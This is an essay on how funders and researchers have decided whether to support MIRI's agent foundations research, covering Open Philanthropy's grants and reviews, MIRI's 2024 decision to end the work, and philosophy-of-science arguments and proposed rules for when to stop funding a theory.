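Some evidence suggests that AI can help find problems as well as solve them. *Conjecture Machines* describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two drugs, and an AI system called Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked on live human liver cells, and neither of his did. Finding a new use for an old drug is much like finding an unplanned use for an old theorem, because in both cases the solution exists but nobody has connected it to the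 problem. Some scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported more insights from other fields.

But the same survey found a tilt toward safer questions, and applying an obscure theory of agents to economics or biology is risky. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries that ideas will become more alike because everyone consults similar models. Biologists in 1955 repeatedly wrote that animals hold back in fights for the good of the species. An AI system trained on their work might have suggested game theory but still chosen the wrong players, as Lewontin did.

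Scientists have not yet handed the choice of problem over to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics often asked what they might investigate, but they typically supplied the specific research question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Nearly all of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is an expectation, not a measured acceleration.

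No AI system has yet found a clear unplanned use for agent foundations. The most promising way for AI to help may be by exposing the theory to more outsiders. An economist who has never heard of reflective oracles can now describe a problem to a system trained on the papers about them, and so can researchers in other fields. If that raised the theory's exposure from 20 to the equivalent of 500 outsiders a year, the chance of a use within three years would be about 8% on the earlier assumptions. A continued lack of uses would also be much stronger evidence against the theory. After another twelve years without one, the chance that the theory was fruitful would fall from 29% to about 9%, compared with 28% if exposure stayed at 20 outsiders a year.

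## How funders and researchers have decided, and better rules

Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $2.65 million in 2019. In those years agent foundations had no clear use beyond its intended one, and most of Open Philanthropy's own advisers doubted the work. MIRI stopped the research in 2024, with about $16 million in reserve, because its leaders thought time was running out. Neither the grants nor the decision to stop depended much on whether other fields had found the mathematics useful.

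### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to evaluate, so it set up a review before making its first grant. MIRI picked five recent results it considered especially noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured results by newer staff, to give some idea of what another new researcher might add. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

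Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers read each of the four papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. A fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda could make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

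Overall, the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer-checked proofs, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

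The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems on the agenda would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ten years later, that scenario looks likely, because the strongest AI systems all use deep learning and some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best human researchers by 2028.

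Some of these doubts were older than the review. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a discussion with MIRI's leaders, Steinhardt questioned whether people had to build safety into an AI system from the ground up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some careless AI project 30 years later, and that the builders would have to share his level of concern from the start. The planned use of the theory therefore depended on who built advanced AI and how.

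Open Philanthropy preferred recent work partly to avoid a conflict of interest, since older papers might include collaborations with Christiano. He was one of the three inventors of reflective oracles, the formalism that people outside MIRI have since used most. Unfortunately, the reflective oracles paper was not among the five chosen, so the reviewers never assessed that formalism.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence, but it was also true that a qualified stranger could not check MIRI's progress in a reasonable time, which is a serious problem for a funder. MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, and accepted that weak exposition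 might have been to blame.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it. It thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. Most of the other reasons had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI the right values, it brought people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

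The funder planned to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years. To renew the grant, it would probably need a stronger case for the theory's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Almost any good news could have met the last condition.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer, whom it did not name, was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety since then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers remained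 sceptical on balance, but it now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable.

One good review is weaker evidence if a funder has consulted many people. Suppose a reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of being enthusiastic about a theory that will never be fruitful. With 13 independent reviewers, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. But MIRI considered logical induction more significant than the earlier papers, and the eight academics had not seen it. The new review was decent evidence that the mathematics was good, though it could not show that anyone would use it.

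The lack of applications did matter to Dewey. In 2017 he wrote that he had looked for cases in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and had found none. Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, which are closely related to MIRI's work, did not seem to have helped either, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI inspired them. He estimated that a mature version of MIRI's theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people align early advanced AI if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance given the other research.

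Still, Dewey did not treat a lack of outside interest as decisive. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication for how few philosophers had taken it up. He could rely on the judgment of a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously. He had no such reason to discount experts' indifference to the rest of the agenda.

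According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the 2017 grant covered half of the annual budget MIRI expected to be able to use, on condition that MIRI raised the other half elsewhere. This gave other donors some say over whether MIRI should grow. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

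The three grants total $6.9 million, but this isn't the cost of agent foundations, because the two larger grants were for general support and MIRI's main effort from 2017 to 2020 went into a different, engineering-heavy line of research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this research had "largely failed".

### A donor who disagreed

An individual donor who had read the 2016 review gave money to MIRI despite sharing some of the reviewers' doubts. The donor thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. Stating a problem precisely can be the hard part of solving it, and supervision helps more in an established field than in a new one. Reflective oracles were one example of impressive work that the reviewers had not considered. The donor had also once thought decision theory irrelevant to AI safety, and saw how it might matter only after MIRI's researchers had spent more than a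 year trying to explain it.

A separate argument was that an extra dollar would do more at MIRI than at other groups working on AI safety. Those groups had money but too few people, whereas MIRI had candidates to hire and had just missed its fundraising target. The donor guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone giving money instead of labour. As AI improved, short-term safety work would also attract other funding, so charitable donations could do more for long-term work. This was a good argument at the time because it did not require agent foundations to be the best research available, but it weakens once the theorists have enough money.

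### MIRI's decision in 2024

By 2024 MIRI had enough money, but it announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but rapid AI progress had made them increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders still praised the team's work, and had considered changing its focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding.

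That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020 and was now campaigning for an international suspension of frontier AI research. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. MIRI judged that the mathematics would probably come too late, but did not claim to have found a flaw in it. Better theorems might therefore not have changed its decision.

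A reader commenting under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organization that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research that the extra time was for. Part of the answer is that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment. But the reader pointed out that those smarter people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

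A year before the team left MIRI, David Manheim responded to Yudkowsky's view that timelines had become too short for this research. Manheim thought giving up was premature. He had earlier surveyed the debate with Issa Rice in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), which called the research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

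Manheim argued that much experimental safety research investigates problems that theorists identified years earlier. Some of it does, but experimenters adopted the theorists' questions more often than their theorems. He also argued that nobody knows how much time is left, and that short timelines hurt every approach. But they hurt theory more, because people working on current models can use their results at once. He added that if people align the first human-level systems, they might gain a decade or two before far more intelligent ones arrive, and would then need a theory that holds for those too.

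His argument about resources is the most persuasive, because it does not depend on a forecast. Research on the safety of language models was no longer very short of money, and people who are good at this kind of mathematics often would not be good at machine learning. Stopping the theoretical work would therefore free up little that language model research needed.

### Who pays now

Shallow Review, a 2025 survey of AI safety research, lists no funder or headcount for agent foundations itself. It lists three full-time researchers for a closely related program, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Their funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (UC Santa Cruz, *Open call*, 2026).

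The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million of the investor Jaan Tallinn's money in 2026. Half was for its main track, where six recommenders assess applications, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a "speculation grant". *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists efforts to restrict AI among Tallinn's priorities, so theorists may be competing with campaigners for the same money.

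The Cooperative AI Foundation has offered longer grants for work closer to game theory. It gave Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to study the foundations of decision theory and game theory for AI systems that need to cooperate. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited proposals on how AI agents with different owners interact. Meulemans and his colleagues used reflective oracles to study much the same subject, so a theorist could apply for this money without mentioning agent foundations.

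### May one always wait longer?

Philosophers of science argued about similar decisions around 1970. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members do not give up, and other assumptions around it that they adjust when something goes wrong. By his test, as the lecture slides *Frameworks* (2020) summarize it, a programme is progressive if the adjustments extend it to new cases or make it more precise, and degenerating if they only cover existing problems.

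Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently". He thought that criticism works slowly and that even a refutation does not end a programme. He also applied the idea outside empirical science, calling inductive logic, Carnap's field, a degenerating programme. That example should make funders cautious about such judgments, because Solomonoff's version of Kolmogorov complexity had already come out of the same field.

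Agent foundations is mildly progressive by Lakatos's test. Researchers first used reflective oracles for single-round games, then for repeated games, and then for prediction without any other players. Functional decision theory has progressed less, and the definition missing in 2017 is still missing.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that leniency is not a rule unless it has a time limit. If it is reasonable to wait for a programme to recover, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer, so nobody has to stop. In 1971 Lakatos replied that people may rationally stick to a degenerating programme, provided they admit its poor record and do not deceive themselves about the risk. But he expected them to do so mostly in private. He thought journals should reject their papers and foundations should refuse them money.

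Lakatos's reply leaves the researcher free to continue and puts the burden on the funder, who still needs to know when to stop. A funder can answer Feyerabend with the odds from the previous section, because each year without a use makes funding another year a slightly worse bargain. Suppose a theory starts with a 30% chance of ever being fruitful and, if it is, the median lag is ten years. The chance of a first use in the coming year is 2.0% at the start, 1.1% after twelve years without one and 0.3% after thirty. If a year of work costs $1 million and a use would be worth $100 million, the funder should stop when the yearly chance falls below 1%, which happens after 13 years. These figures are invented, and someone who thought a use was worth far more would wait much longer, but they would have to say how much more instead of simply asking for another year.

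Money also affects the record that funders use to judge a theory. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos wrote that a brilliant school backed by a rich society might push "any fantastic programme ahead". A funder who supports a theory generously and then takes the number of papers as a sign of promise may be measuring little more than the size of the grant.

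In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. In his view people should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue one that has solved few if it is now solving them faster than its rivals. Open Philanthropy similarly gave MIRI more funding for its research in 2017 while remaining sceptical of that research.

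It is hard to say whether agent foundations is progressing faster than its rivals. Shallow Review lists six papers for the three people working on Kosoy's agenda, or two each. It lists 44 papers for the 50 to 100 people working on sparse coding, a method of finding concepts inside neural networks, or less than one each. By this crude measure the theorists are more productive, but such lists are probably incomplete, and counting papers doesn't measure how many problems have been solved.

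### Five rules and three old theories

A good funding rule would have kept game theory and Kolmogorov complexity going at a reasonable cost, while limiting the money for weak applications of catastrophe theory. The table gives a rough idea of what five rules would have done.

| Rule | Game theory | Kolmogorov complexity | Catastrophe theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated milestones fixed in advance | Keeps it going if the milestone is a theorem, ends it if the milestone is success in economics | Keeps it going | Keeps the physics, ends most of the social science |
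| Small, long grants | Affordable, but of little help in reaching biology | Lasts until the first lasting use | Limits the waste |
| Paying for contact with other fields | Might bring biology forward | Might save up to 11 years | Encourages more weak models |
| Outside review of single results | Could reject important work | Could undervalue the first lasting use | Approves the theorem, rejects the worst applications |
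| A share tied to the chance of long timelines | Steady money | Steady money | Steady money, including for weak work |

Whether a research program meets a dated milestone depends on what the funder asks for. A foundation that demanded a useful application in economics within ten years of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book would have stopped funding the work in 1954. If it had asked for a proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, Nash would have met the deadline in 1950. Kolmogorov wanted a good definition of randomness, and Martin-Löf supplied one within a few years. A funder who held Zeeman to his own ten-year timetable for testing catastrophe theory would have dropped most of the social science by 1986 and kept the physics.

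Milestones should therefore be either the next step a theory needs or a test it could fail. For agent foundations, a funder could ask for the missing definition in functional decision theory by the end of 2028. It could also ask that someone outside the field use one of the formalisms to solve a problem of their own. Proving more theorems would be a poor milestone because AI systems can now prove so many.

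Small grants spread over many years give researchers time at low cost. At $500,000 a year, and ignoring interest and inflation, the $6.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in three grants would have lasted almost 14 years. That is about as long as the gap between Kolmogorov's paper of 1965 and Paul's lower bound of 1979. The same funding for game theorists, starting in 1944, would have run out 15 years before Maynard Smith and Price's paper. A longer grant would hardly have helped biology, where a lack of mathematics was not the cause of the delay. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to Conitzer's laboratory, at about $100,000 a year, is a modern example of this approach.

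Contact with other fields might have shortened the lag for Kolmogorov complexity by up to 11 years, if someone had shown Barzdin's paper to the people working on lower bounds. It might have helped game theory less, because few biologists in 1955 were asking the questions that the theory could answer. For catastrophe theory, more contact would have led to more studies like the one of Gartree Prison. It seems best for funders to pay outsiders who bring a problem on which a theory could fail, rather than pay insiders to advertise the theory.

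A paid term of study might be enough, since Maynard Smith needed only a sabbatical term. If 20 outsiders learned agent foundations this way and remembered it for ten years, they would add 200 outsider-years. On the previous section's assumptions, that gives about a 1.3% chance of an unplanned use, which is small but higher than the 0.4% from doing nothing for three years.

Reviewers of single results are better at checking theorems than at predicting their uses. Thom's theorem would have passed review easily. Paul's new proof of an old theorem might not have, and von Neumann and Morgenstern would have reviewed the Princeton results harshly. Reviews of applications are more useful. A competent statistician could have rejected the Gartree study, and a physicist would have been impressed by Berry's experiments. A funder who has a theory reviewed should let the reviewers choose some of the papers.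 In 2016, that might have led Open Philanthropy's reviewers to the work on reflective oracles.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2017 for spreading money across approaches. According to a comment under *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, she thought MIRI's research was useful because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. The NYU lecture slides *Lakatos Laudan Feyerabend* also raise the possibility of hedging by having some scientists work in progressive traditions and others in degenerating ones. Neither argument establishes how much money to give.

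A funder can set the amount by multiplying the chance of long timelines by the share the theory would deserve if long timelines were certain. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that there is time after 2028, and would give agent foundations 5% of its alignment money in that case. Agent foundations should then get 2.5% today. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are 620 full-time technical AI safety researchers, and 2.5% of them is about 16 people. Shallow Review's figures for Kosoy's agenda and two neighbouring lines of theory add up to between 5 and 23 people. On these assumptions the current effort is about the right size, and critics and defenders who want a very different amount of effort presumably disagree about the timelines or the 5%.

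The share depends on how long the funder can wait, not on the theory's record, so a funder could not have used this rule to distinguish between the three older theories. The rule works better as a limit on total funding. Within that limit, a funder could spend most of the money on small, long-term grants and terms of study for outsiders, and use milestones to decide which grants to renew.

### The researcher's choice

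If a funder supports 50 independent projects, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A researcher who spends a career on one of them has a 2% chance of success and may have nothing to show for it. The funder can therefore be right to pay for all 50 even if most of the researchers would be happier elsewhere. Real projects in agent foundations share people and assumptions, so they are more likely to fail together than independent projects would be.

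Researchers deciding whether to stay in agent foundations have to consider what else they would do. A mathematician with little talent for experiments gives up less by staying than someone who could do equally good work on current models. Interest also matters, since few people do good mathematics for years on a subject that bores them. Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it applies here, because someone can work on a theory for several years while thinking it will probably fail.

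Researchers also lose time when a funder withdraws support. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that ended with MIRI closing the team, and then on applying for grants and jobs. After a little over a month without a job he had no funding, so he set up a page where readers could pay him directly and went back to his research. An independent funder could avoid much of this at little cost by giving a year's notice before ending a grant.

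In the discussion of the 2016 donation, a member of MIRI's board had made a broader case for giving researchers financial security, arguing that those who worry about their next grant choose problems that are easy to explain, which may be the wrong ones in a new field. The board member accepted that secure researchers might be less productive on average, but expected their best work to be better and thought that most of the value came from the best work.

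However, a long grant makes it easier for a researcher to drift, which makes a personal stopping rule more necessary. This could be a dated note saying what they expect to have achieved by a given time and what they will do if they haven't. Alex_Altair, who had no testable theory after a little over three years, could write down what he expects to have after six years and give the note to a colleague who doubts he will get there.
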